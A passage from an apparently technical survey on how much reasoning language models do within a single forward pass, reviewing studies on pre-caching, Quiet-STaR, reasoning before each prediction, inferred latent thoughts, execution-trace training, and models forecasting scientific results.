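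sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀)

The sine of the current number is useless at its own position, but a two-layer model can get a much lower loss by computing one sine at each position and adding them up later than by computing ten at once. The table shows the losses. For comparison, always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

| Positions with the switch on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
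|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models computed the sines in advance, and the researchers could read them from the internal states. With the switch on at 1% of positions, the model had about a 90% chance of never needing a given sine, but it still learned to compute the sines in advance.

The effect on natural text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on passages of 64 tokens and got a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Reading the earlier text therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs.

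The remaining 0.12 nats per token is a small share of the loss, but over a 500-token proof it would add up to 60 nats, about the loss saved by solving 29 steps that each have eight equally likely candidates. The average doesn't show which tokens benefit, and the gain may come from slight improvements on hundreds of ordinary tokens. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short to contain most of the preparation that might help with a long proof.

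Wu and colleagues tested the open Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the benefit of pre-caching grew with size. Current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result may greatly understate how much they pre-cache. In a separate multiplication test, padding the numbers with extra zeros improved an ordinary model and made a myopic one worse. This suggests that the ordinary model used the passes at the zeros for calculation, much as larger models use rows of dots.

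*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers trained a simple linear predictor on the model's internal state to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. Features that training had shaped for later positions contributed less to these predictions than features for the next token did. However, a feature can help prepare for later text without pointing to a particular word. For example, a carry is useful later in a sum but doesn't determine any digit by itself.

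How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the internal states of models trained on an artificial grammar contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while those of models trained to find paths through a graph contained comparatively more about distant tokens.

Large models can also do unrelated work while predicting an easy token. In the 2026 Anthropic study, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers, and finally the rest of the word. Because the prompt asked for the calculation, this is only weak evidence that the model prepares the hard lines of a proof in the same way without being told.

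### Ordinary text without the intermediate steps

Another experiment with the Jacobian lens tested how much ordinary prediction relies on unspoken concepts like "spider". At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest words on the lens's list from the model's state, across a range of layers. They left in any word the model was about to say, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its output.

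In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. But at most positions in ordinary text, the predictions changed much less. This fits the idea that most tokens need little hidden computation. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. It did much worse at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets.

In ordinary text, the predictions that changed most depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without that inference, the model still wrote fluently but fell back on a generic continuation. On GSM8K, removing the concepts did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because it could read the intermediate results in the text it had already written.

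### Searching and backtracking

An author who spends an afternoon on a construction tries one, finds out why it fails and uses that failure to choose the next. Researchers in these studies have traced simpler computations, including short chains of steps, parallel routes to one answer, and two candidate rhymes held at the same time. None of these computations involves testing a candidate, rejecting it and going back to try another.

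In principle, later layers could suppress a candidate that earlier layers produced. But each new attempt would have to fit in the remaining layers, so only a few attempts could follow one another. A network has more room to compare candidates in parallel. The lens typically finds about 25 active words at a time, although several of them may describe a single idea. These words account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's state, so the model could be comparing more candidates than the lens can detect.

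Another experiment in the 2026 study shows how a network settles on one candidate. The researchers blended the input for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, its state was close to the state for one country or the other. The sentences contained no later evidence against the chosen country, so the experiment can't show whether the network could have changed its choice.

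The lack of backtracking in these cases is weak evidence that it never happens. The researchers mostly used short prompts whose intermediate steps they could guess, which made them easier to recognize. Nobody knows in advance which failed constructions a model might try while predicting a proof. In a chain of thought, backtracking is easy to see because the model writes "wait", abandons an approach and starts another.

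## Training experiments that add thinking before each prediction

Researchers can also let a model write a thought before it predicts each token of someone else's text. If the loss at a token then falls, the model was able to infer something that it had not worked out in a single forward pass. Thinking can't remove the loss that comes from the author's free choices.

### A thought after every token

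In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on ordinary web pages to think before each prediction. In an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers and was then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Quiet-STaR uses the next words in a text as the answer, so it needs no questions. Its training repeats three steps.

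The model first writes a short thought after every token of a passage. For "the cat sat", it writes one thought after "the", another after "the cat" and a third after "the cat sat". It writes these thoughts in parallel, because writing them one position at a time would be very slow. A single run over a passage produces a prediction at every position, so one run can add the first token to every thought, the next run can add the second, and so on. When extending a thought, the model can use the passage up to that point and the thought's own earlier tokens, but not the other thoughts.

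The model then predicts the next token both with and without the thought. A small extra network, called the mixing head, looks at the model's internal state in the two cases and chooses a weight w for combining the scores of the possible tokens:

final scores = w × (scores with the thought) + (1 − w) × (scores without it)

Mistral was not trained on text with thoughts in the middle of sentences, so at first the thoughts would make its predictions worse. The mixing head can limit this effect by keeping w small until the thoughts become useful.

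In the last step, the model learns which thoughts helped. It writes at least two different thoughts at each position, and each thought earns a reward:

reward = log p(next few tokens | this thought) − log(average of that probability over all the thoughts)

Suppose the author's next few tokens have a probability of 8% after one thought and 2% after another. The average is 5%, so the rewards are ln(8/5) = 0.47 and ln(2/5) = −0.92. Training makes the first thought more likely. The second has no effect, because Zelikman and colleagues found that training was more stable when they ignored negative rewards.

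The reward covers several tokens because a thought can be right about a sentence's meaning without identifying its first word. Using more than one token in the reward added 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.3 on GSM8K.

The table gives the model's accuracy on two sets of questions that it had to answer without a visible chain of thought. The model was not trained on either set.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
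|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| After Quiet-STaR on general web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| After Quiet-STaR on mathematical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Longer thoughts produced larger gains, although in several runs accuracy eventually declined during training. The model also wrote hidden thoughts during these tests, so the table doesn't show that it can do more in a single pass.

Hidden thoughts helped much less than a full chain of thought. On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, Mistral got 40.6% right when it wrote out its reasoning eight times and gave the most common answer. With hidden thoughts inside the written reasoning, it got 47.7% right, or nine more problems.

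### Which predictions improved

Thinking hardly improved the prediction for the average token. The gains were concentrated on hard tokens. On those, the model also did better than a copy trained on the same pages without thoughts, so the extra training text can't explain the gains. This fits the loss measurements in which about half of all tokens had a low loss throughout training.

Zelikman and colleagues looked more closely at one mathematical text. Thinking seemed to help most where the model could use relevant knowledge, such as when predicting the name of a theorem that applied or the start of the next step in a proof. The author may also have done unwritten work at these points. However, a single text is weak evidence, and recalling a theorem's name takes far less work than finding a new construction.

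The published examples of helpful thoughts are modest. On a chemistry page that broke off after "magnesium nitride can be", the model started to write the equation for making the compound from magnesium and nitrogen. The author had continued with "formed by heating the metal". Another page, on how to prove that two sets are equal, broke off after "The first of these tends to", which referred to one half of the proof. The model's thought continued with "to be the more difficult", and the author had called it "trickiest for students". This thought contained no mathematics, but it roughly paraphrased the author's words and so made them easier to predict.

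The thoughts were also very short. One of the main versions used 12 tokens, which adds nearly 400 layers of serial depth in a 32-layer model like Mistral 7B. But 12 tokens are barely enough to state one idea, let alone to try it, reject it and try another. The small average gain therefore shows only that 12 tokens of thought from a 7-billion-parameter model remove little of the loss that comes from unfinished inference. Unfinished inference could still account for much of the loss.

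### Long reasoning about a single word

Models that reason at length can generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before making one prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) started with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already reason this way, and trained it to predict the text of solutions to competition mathematics problems. They took 4,428 problems with their solutions from the OmniMATH collection and used a smaller model to discard positions where the next token was easy to guess.

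At each remaining position, the model wrote eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. A prediction received a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the author's next token or tokens, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the model predicted correctly on 200 held-out samples. Each row covers positions selected by the model's entropy when it predicted without a chain of thought, so the last row contains the hardest tokens.

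| Entropy of direct prediction | Direct prediction | Thinking first, before this training | Thinking first, after this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Above 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Above 1.5 | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Accuracy in the middle column is more likely low because the model didn't understand the task than because thinking ruins prediction. The model had learned to solve problems and state the answers, not to guess the next word of someone else's solution. Its accuracy also collapsed in the row that includes the easier tokens, where a failure to make difficult inferences can't be the main cause.

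After training, thinking raised accuracy on the hardest tokens by 3.3 points. This matched the accuracy of a related model with 32 billion parameters predicting directly, but the gain is small for so much extra computation.

One possible reason is that writers can often choose among several acceptable words. If every hard token were an even choice among five words, no predictor could be right more than 20% of the time, however long it thought. If a quarter of these tokens instead had only one possible continuation, and thinking always found it, accuracy on them would rise to 40%. In one example of the trained model's reasoning, a text about the length of vectors breaks off after "we can go over some". The model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", then tries to recall which usually comes next in teaching materials. Knowledge of authors' habits can help here, but the next word can't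 be deduced from the mathematics.

A second explanation fits the results equally well. Many hard tokens may depend on inferences that a 14-billion-parameter model can't make even with a long chain of thought. If so, a stronger model would gain more from thinking, but it would gain little if the choices were free. Dong and colleagues did not count how many valid continuations each position had, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

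Some of the 3.3 points may come from training on OmniMATH solutions rather than from thinking. The trained model had 1,000 training steps on these solutions and could have learned their usual phrasing, while the direct predictor in the table had no such training. A fairer comparison would train the direct predictor on the same solutions. The researchers did train a copy on them by ordinary next-token prediction, but they used it in a different test, where models answered mathematical questions. Ordinary training lowered accuracy on that test from 51.2% to 10.7%, while training with thinking before each token raised it to 56.3%.

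The 200 samples come from one kind of writing, and tokens from the same solution share an author and a topic, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would. Accuracy was also still improving as training continued, so more training could widen the gap.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to loss. If thinking raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 30% while some other token has 40%, the loss on that token falls by 1.1 nats but accuracy stays the same. Loss can also rise without a drop in accuracy. A reward for exact matches doesn't encourage a model to spread probability over several plausible words, so the model may learn to put nearly all of it on one word even where others would fit, which raises its loss whenever the author picked another.

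### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

A thought written before each token has to be found without any knowledge of what the author wrote next. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, started from the finished text instead and tried to reconstruct the thinking behind it. They treat that thinking as a hidden variable Z, and the text as X:

p(X) = Σ p(Z) · p(X | Z)

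For every thought Z the author might have had, the sum includes the probability of Z times the probability of the text X given Z. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict X directly, but Ruan and colleagues wanted a model to learn to write a plausible Z first.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, to generate the thinking behind web pages, since the people who wrote the pages had not recorded it. They cut the pages into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, they gave GPT-4o-mini the chunk and the text before it, and had it write out the background knowledge and reasoning that the writer had left out. For example, one page about principal component analysis, a method for simplifying data, included an instruction to shift the data so that its average is zero. The inserted thought gave the reason, which is that the variances would otherwise be misleading.

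#### Paying for the thought

A thought written by someone who has seen the answer can reveal it. In the earlier example of a proof with eight equally likely next steps, a thought that names the author's step makes the next line certain and seems to reduce the loss by 2.08 nats. But a model that hasn't seen the line must come up with that thought itself. If it does so only one time in eight, the thought adds a loss of 2.08 nats, so the total loss stays the same. The total falls only if reasoning makes the right thought more likely than one in eight, for instance by ruling out some of the other steps.

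Ruan and colleagues take this cost into account by using a lower bound on the probability of the text:

log p(X) ≥ average of log [p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)]

p(Z, X) is the probability that the model writes the thought and then the text, and q(Z | X) is the probability that it produces the thought after reading the text. In the example, a model that has read the line always produces the right thought, so q is 1. The bound is then log(1/8), the same as for a model that spreads its probability equally over all eight steps.

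One network learned both tasks. For each chunk, a coin flip determined whether the thought came before or after the text. Putting the thought first trained the network to think and then write, while putting it second trained the network to explain what it had just read.

#### Results on mathematics questions

The researchers trained TinyLlama further on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, with and without the inferred thoughts. Every version trained on 8 billion tokens in total. One version had new pages throughout, while the others repeated their material several times.

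| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Fresh pages, about 17 times as much original text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding the thoughts helped more than adding a large amount of new text. The thoughts also helped more when each one was next to the passage it explained. When the researchers mixed them with unrelated passages, the GSM8K score was only 20.2%.

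All the models wrote a chain of thought in these tests, so the scores show that TinyLlama became better at reasoning in writing, but not whether it could do any more in a single pass. The result still supports Newman's worry about learning from finished work, because adding a plausible account of the process made the same pages far more useful for learning to reason.

#### The stronger teacher

TinyLlama may simply have copied the reasoning of GPT-4o-mini, which is much better at mathematics. The paraphrases partly control for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too and they helped less. But the two kinds of text may not contain the same amount of GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

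Ruan and colleagues reply to this objection with a procedure in which TinyLlama writes the thoughts itself. It first learns the format from 240 million tokens of web pages with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. It then writes four candidate thoughts for each chunk of a separate set of pages, and one of them is drawn at random with a probability proportional to its weight:

weight = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

A thought gets a high weight if the model could plausibly have had it before reading the chunk and it makes the chunk likely, and a low weight if it is obvious only in hindsight. The researchers train the original TinyLlama again on the pages with the chosen thoughts, and the resulting model writes the thoughts for the next round.

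Scores on MATH improved over three rounds, and the bound on the loss improved over four. The models also beat copies trained for equally long on the same pages without thoughts. Because each round used the same pages and started again from the original TinyLlama, the improvement between rounds must have come from better thoughts. Choosing among more candidates also helped. Few-shot scores on GSM8K declined over the rounds, perhaps because training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at reading word problems. The decline disappeared after training on GSM8K itself.

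This partly answers the objection, since TinyLlama needed no further help from the teacher to improve on the thoughts it had learned to write. But every run began with GPT-4o-mini's examples, so the experiments don't show that a small model could discover the reasoning behind finished text on its own.

### Loss on ordinary web pages

A model can become better at answering mathematics questions without becoming better at predicting text. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Ruan and colleagues saw no improvement in loss from latent thoughts on mathematical web pages. Ruan and colleagues do report that loss on held-out pages fell from round to round. Both can be true because a model can improve over several rounds without reaching a lower loss than one trained on the plain text.

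Kim and colleagues did find an improvement, on general web pages. They trained models with 300 million parameters from scratch on 200 million tokens, a very small amount by current standards. They used Llama 3.1 8B to write up to 32 additional pieces of text for each page, and tried three ways of using them: adding rephrased versions as separate documents, joining all the versions of a page into one long "megadoc", or inserting thoughts at regular points in the original page.

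| Training text | Loss in nats per token | Equivalent amount of original text | Gain on three question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 3.55 | 1 | |
| With separate rephrasings | 3.41 | 1.48 | 5 points |
| With joined rephrasings | about 3.37 | 1.64 | 6 points |
| With inserted thoughts | about 3.34 | 1.80 | 9 points |

The third column shows how many times as much original text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. The two approximate losses come from applying the paper's formula relating loss to data to these figures.

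Kim and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary pages with no thoughts in them, so the models made each prediction in a single pass. Training with written thoughts lowered this loss by about 0.21 nats per token. This is what we would expect if a network learns to do internally the reasoning written out in the thoughts.

The size of the gain, however, suggests that most of it comes from small improvements on ordinary tokens. Over 500 tokens, 0.21 nats per token adds up to 105 nats, about as much as a model would gain by working out 50 steps that each had eight equally likely answers. Few web pages contain anything like that many hidden inferences. Separate rephrasings, which add no reasoning, also produced two thirds of the gain.

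Part of the advantage came from longer training. A model that sees the same small set of pages too often starts to memorize them. The megadocs delayed this, so the models could train for about five times as many steps. When Kim and colleagues used the training settings that worked best for separate rephrasings, the megadocs were still better, but their lead no longer grew as the amount of text increased.

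Compared with separate rephrasings, the best megadoc method lowered the loss by another 0.24 nats on Python code but by only 0.08 on Wikipedia articles. The experiment doesn't separate two possible reasons for the larger gain on code: code may depend more on inference, and it often depends on definitions much earlier in a file, which practice with long documents would help a model use.

Several differences could explain why Kim and colleagues saw loss improve when Ruan and colleagues apparently did not. Kim and colleagues trained new models on general text instead of continuing to train an existing one on mathematics. They also used up to 32 thoughts per page and carefully tuned how much plain text to mix in. They did not test which of these differences mattered.

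The objection about a stronger teacher applies here too. Kim and colleagues respond by training a student with 1.5 billion parameters, which gained even more from the added text than the small one did. If the benefit came only from the gap between teacher and student, a more capable student should gain less. But the larger student was trained on only 200 million tokens of original text, while Llama 3.1 was trained on trillions. The inserted thoughts could therefore supply facts and phrases missing from both students' original text. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which models learn from thoughts they generated themselves, including Quiet-STaR and *RLP*, a more recent method by Hatamizadeh and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning during pre-training.

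### More computation without words

A model can also get more computation before a prediction without writing any thoughts. The simplest way is to add a special token that carries no content. Goyal and colleagues trained models to use one, which they called a pause token. The results were weak when they added it to a model after its main training. Zelikman and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 26.9% to 28.8% on CommonsenseQA but fell on GSM8K.

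In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) tested a similar "thinking token". They trained Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K with and without it, and a GPT-2 model on multiplication.

| Training | GSM8K | Two-digit products | Three-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Thinking tokens | 4.5% | 7.3% | 0.01% |
| Written steps | 18.7% | 91.9% | 66.3% |
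| Both | 17.5% | 92.3% | 67.8% |

Written steps made a very large difference, while thinking tokens made almost none. The multiplication figures warrant some caution. A score of zero on two-digit products suggests that the training here did not work well, since GPT-2 Small learned some four-digit products from answers alone in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

Vennam and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same token for a different calculation each time, so that different training examples push its internal representation in conflicting directions. In their experiment, this representation hardly changed during training, whereas those of two separate thinking tokens both changed clearly. But they do not report accuracy with two tokens, so it is unclear whether using them would fix the problem. Like a row of dots, a thinking token also adds no serial depth.

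Looped models add depth by running the same layers several times before making a prediction, with each repetition starting from the results of the last. A 20-layer network that runs its layers five times has the serial depth of a 100-layer network. This should help with two-hop questions because the model can complete the first lookup and then use earlier layers again, as it could with back-patching.

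Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model on general web text. According to Ruan and colleagues' summary, the model's internal states tend to converge as the loops continue. Further loops then change little, so the number of loops overstates how much useful work the model does. If the number of loops is fixed, the model is also still subject to the limits on shallow circuits, although real text may require far less than those limits allow.

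A looped model doesn't have to express its intermediate results in human language, so its loops can add serial depth without the human methods. This could remove the confound in Christiano's comparison. Researchers could train a looped model and a model that writes out its thoughts on the same text, with the same number of serial steps. If the model that writes out its thoughts had a lower loss, that would be evidence that the human methods themselves help.

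## Text whose authors used compilers, experiments and reviewers

A finished text can leave out work other than thinking. A programmer may run a function to see what it returns, a chemist reads a boiling point off an instrument, and an author may add a paragraph because a reviewer asked for it. Yudkowsky's remark on results sections was about this kind of text. A longer chain of thought could help a lot with predicting some of it and hardly at all with the rest.

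A program's output follows from its code and input, so a model could in principle predict it by working through the code. A measurement depends on facts that the earlier text doesn't contain. Someone who knows the field may roughly predict the result, but more thought won't give them the exact value. Reviewers' requests are partly predictable, since many readers would notice a missing control group, but two reviewers of the same draft often want different things.

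### Predicting what a program does

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A language model had written the functions, and the researchers kept only those that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without notes. Each tested model gets a function and an input and has to give the output. One function removes any "a"s from the end of a string, then any "e"s from the end of what remains. For the input "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx", but the function returns "xxxxaa" because the string doesn't end in "a" when the first operation runs.

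| Model | Direct answer | With a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 38.4% | 39.3% |
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 81.9% |

The weakest model gained almost nothing from a chain of thought, probably because a chain helps only if most of its steps are right. GPT-4's direct score means that it often did tracing that would take a person up to a minute in the few passes that wrote the output. Some outputs are easy to guess, though, such as those of functions that return only true or false.

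Gu and colleagues also trained Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 similar functions with their outputs. It reached about the level of GPT-4's direct answers, then stopped improving at just under 70%.

A model can get much better at writing programs without getting better at predicting what they do. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama with further training, solved 73.2% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, up from 53.7%. Its score for predicting programs' outputs stayed practically the same, at 41.2%.

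*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several newer tests. In REval, a model must predict which line will run next, what value a variable has partway through, and what the program returns. REval penalizes a model that gets a later question right after failing an earlier one, because it probably guessed. Another test uses more complex functions that people wrote for programming competitions. On a multilingual set of about 19,000 cases, models trained on Python often did poorly in other languages.

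### Training on execution traces

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, on records of programs running. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace lists the lines in the order they ran and the values of the local variables after each line, information that published code omits.

On the CRUXEval functions, the trained model predicted 66.6% of outputs when it answered directly and 87.7% when it wrote out the full trace. Reasoning in ordinary language raised the score to 94.3% but took more than twice as many tokens. When the prompt used the trace format but asked for the return value immediately, the score was only 58.1%. Even after training on so many traces, the model still relied heavily on writing the steps. *CWM* also reports a score of 83.4% with the reasoning mode switched off, but the model may have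 written some steps in that setting, since it solved 93.3% of GSM8K problems there.

The team also asked CWM whether small programs would ever stop. Half of the 230 programs did, so always answering "yes" would score 50%. CWM scored 37% when it answered directly and 94% with long reasoning. It could score below 50% because saying that a program runs forever earned credit only if CWM also gave an input that causes this. No method can settle this question for every program, so the high score applies only to short, self-contained ones.

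For programs that do stop, the main obstacle is the length of the trace. On CRUXEval, each traced step took about 23 tokens, and CWM can process up to 131,000 tokens at once. It could therefore trace at most about 5,700 steps, while an ordinary computer can run millions of lines of Python in a second. An author can paste in a result that no model could reach by writing a trace, although there may be a shortcut, such as using a formula to add the numbers from 1 to a billion.

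*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where CWM's traces go wrong. Strings accounted for 46% of the CRUXEval outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. When Rahmani nested five operations on numbers, lists or other non-string data, the model got all 70 test cases right. With five nested string operations, it got 25% right. Rahmani attributes the string errors to tokenization. The characters "-." may be one token when they stand alone but be split differently inside a longer string, which makes them hard to find. These errors have little to do with serial depth.

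Rahmani also tested CWM on the permutation problem from the theory section, written as Python code that repeatedly reassigns five variables. Accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 reassignments, even though the model wrote out every intermediate state. Most failures began when the model copied the next command incorrectly. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps.

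### Results that only the world could supply

Suppose a paper reports a percentage to one decimal place. If all 1,000 values from 0.0 to 99.9 were equally likely, the loss on that figure would be 6.9 nats. A model that narrows it to 50 equally likely values still has a loss of 3.9 nats, and some of this comes from sampling and measurement error that no reasoning can remove. Most tests of forecasting cover only the direction of a result, which is easier to predict.

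#### Neuroscience

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the result but keeping the abstract coherent, and human participants chose the version they thought was real. For a language model, the researchers counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice. The models wrote no reasoning, so the test measures what forward passes over the abstract can do on their own.

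The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Counting only the answers from people with the most expertise on each question raised the human score to 66.2%. A forecaster who picks the right one of two results 81.4% of the time, and gives each pick a probability of 81.4%, has an average loss of 0.48 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At the experts' 63.4% accuracy, the loss is 0.66 nats.

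Luo and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorized text such as the Gettysburg Address has a much lower perplexity than other texts that compress equally well, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

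The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they were using the background and methods. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, which suggests that learning from the literature mattered more than having extra layers.

However, scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, and may choose background that leads up to it. The text can therefore contain hints that a scientist planning the experiment would not have, although the human experts saw the same hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. Those models processed the results before the methods, so a high score doesn't require reasoning forward from a method to its outcome.

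#### Social science

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how different Americans would answer under each condition, then predicted each effect from the difference between conditions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. To check for leakage, they looked separately at studies that were still unpublished, and accuracy remained high. The published version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

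A correlation shows whether a model ranks effects well, but not whether it predicts their size accurately. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model's predictions of certain effects were on average 13.2 times too large. Those experiments used simulated people, so the figure may not carry over to real ones. But errors of that kind would leave a correlation unchanged and still produce a high loss on the published numbers.

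Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to 276 economics field experiments and predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly. Accuracy varied widely between experiments, and those on ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict.

Data from earlier experiments can improve such forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on individual answers from 210 past experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before this training.

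#### AI research

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell from descriptions of two research ideas which did better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from past papers and let it search earlier literature. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The system chose correctly 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 52%. The comparison somewhat understates the untrained model's ability, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed.

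For a human baseline, five specialists judged each of 45 pairs on language-processing topics, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the human score to 27, two fewer than the system. On 35 unpublished ideas, which can't have leaked into the training data, the system scored 63.6%.

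Wen and colleagues found that written reasoning did not help GPT-4.1. When they trained it to write its own chains of thought before choosing, its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% after training on the outcomes alone. They suspect that the chains were unsound, because a model that starts near chance has little good reasoning to learn from. Past results also helped in two more recent studies. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past comparisons matched or beat frontier models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which used over 2,600 experimental records, found that adding knowledge from earlier experiments could improve predictions more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort.

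Researchers run an experiment because they can't work out the answer, so a successful forecast of the result has to draw on regularities in earlier results. Forecasting of this kind therefore mostly compresses those regularities rather than the author's deliberation.

### Changes that other people asked for

A published paper may say that the authors repeated their analysis without the two oldest participants, but it usually won't say that a reviewer demanded this. A model could predict the sentence if the weakness is obvious from the methods, but it can't determine which of several reasonable checks this reviewer wanted. Wen and colleagues cite a 75.8% rate of agreement between reviewers on whether to accept a paper at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. Since the conference rejects most submissions, two reviewers would often agree by chance. If experts who have read the whole draft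 can't reliably predict each other's verdicts, a model reading the first page of the final version will do worse.

Software projects keep better records of revision than journals do. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can discuss and send back before accepting. In a smaller experiment, *CWM* trained 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, adding one kind of record at a time, and measured their loss on developers' patches for the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The last column of the table shows how many of these issues the models fixed after further training.

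| Training text | CRUXEval outputs | Loss on developers' patches | Loss on AI agents' work records | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither traces nor revision records | 45.4% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests added | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Execution traces also added | 73.9% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Agents' work records also added | 74.5% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

Pull requests lowered the loss on developers' patches by 14%. Execution traces made the models far better at predicting what code does, but lowered the loss on the patches by only another 0.01. Predicting most tokens in a patch may not require knowing exactly what the program will do, or the models may not have used that knowledge when predicting ordinary code.

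The agents' work records came from AI systems that read files, ran tests and edited code until they judged a bug fixed. These records are close to the records of process that Newman wanted. Training on them helped the models fix more issues but did not change their loss on the finished patches. A model can therefore learn to repair a bug step by step without getting better at predicting the finished patch in a single pass.

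This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of review. A patch combines what its author thought of, what the tests revealed and what colleagues requested. The pull requests may also have helped by showing the models how programmers lay out a patch. A cleaner test would compare the loss on the first submitted version of a change with the loss on the accepted version, and give the model the reviewers' comments in one condition. If the comments greatly lowered the loss on the revised lines, but the model's own reasoning did not, the information the model lacked must have come from the reviewers.

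When the whole edit history is available, the final version can be computed from it. LoCoDiff gives a model every recorded change to a file, and the model must produce the file's final contents. Even so, all the models compared in *CWM* did worse as the histories grew longer.

### Errors that checking removes

Compilers, tests and reviewers also make finished text easier to predict, because they help writers remove mistakes. A correct step in a proof often follows from the lines before it, but a model that reasons perfectly could still have a high loss on a mistake in a first draft, because the mistake doesn't follow from those lines. Checking can therefore lower the entropy of a text as well as add information to it.

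Syntax errors are the simplest case. A compiler rejects them, so they are rare in programs people have run and published. Nearly all of the code structures that SantaCoder predicted worst had syntax errors around them.

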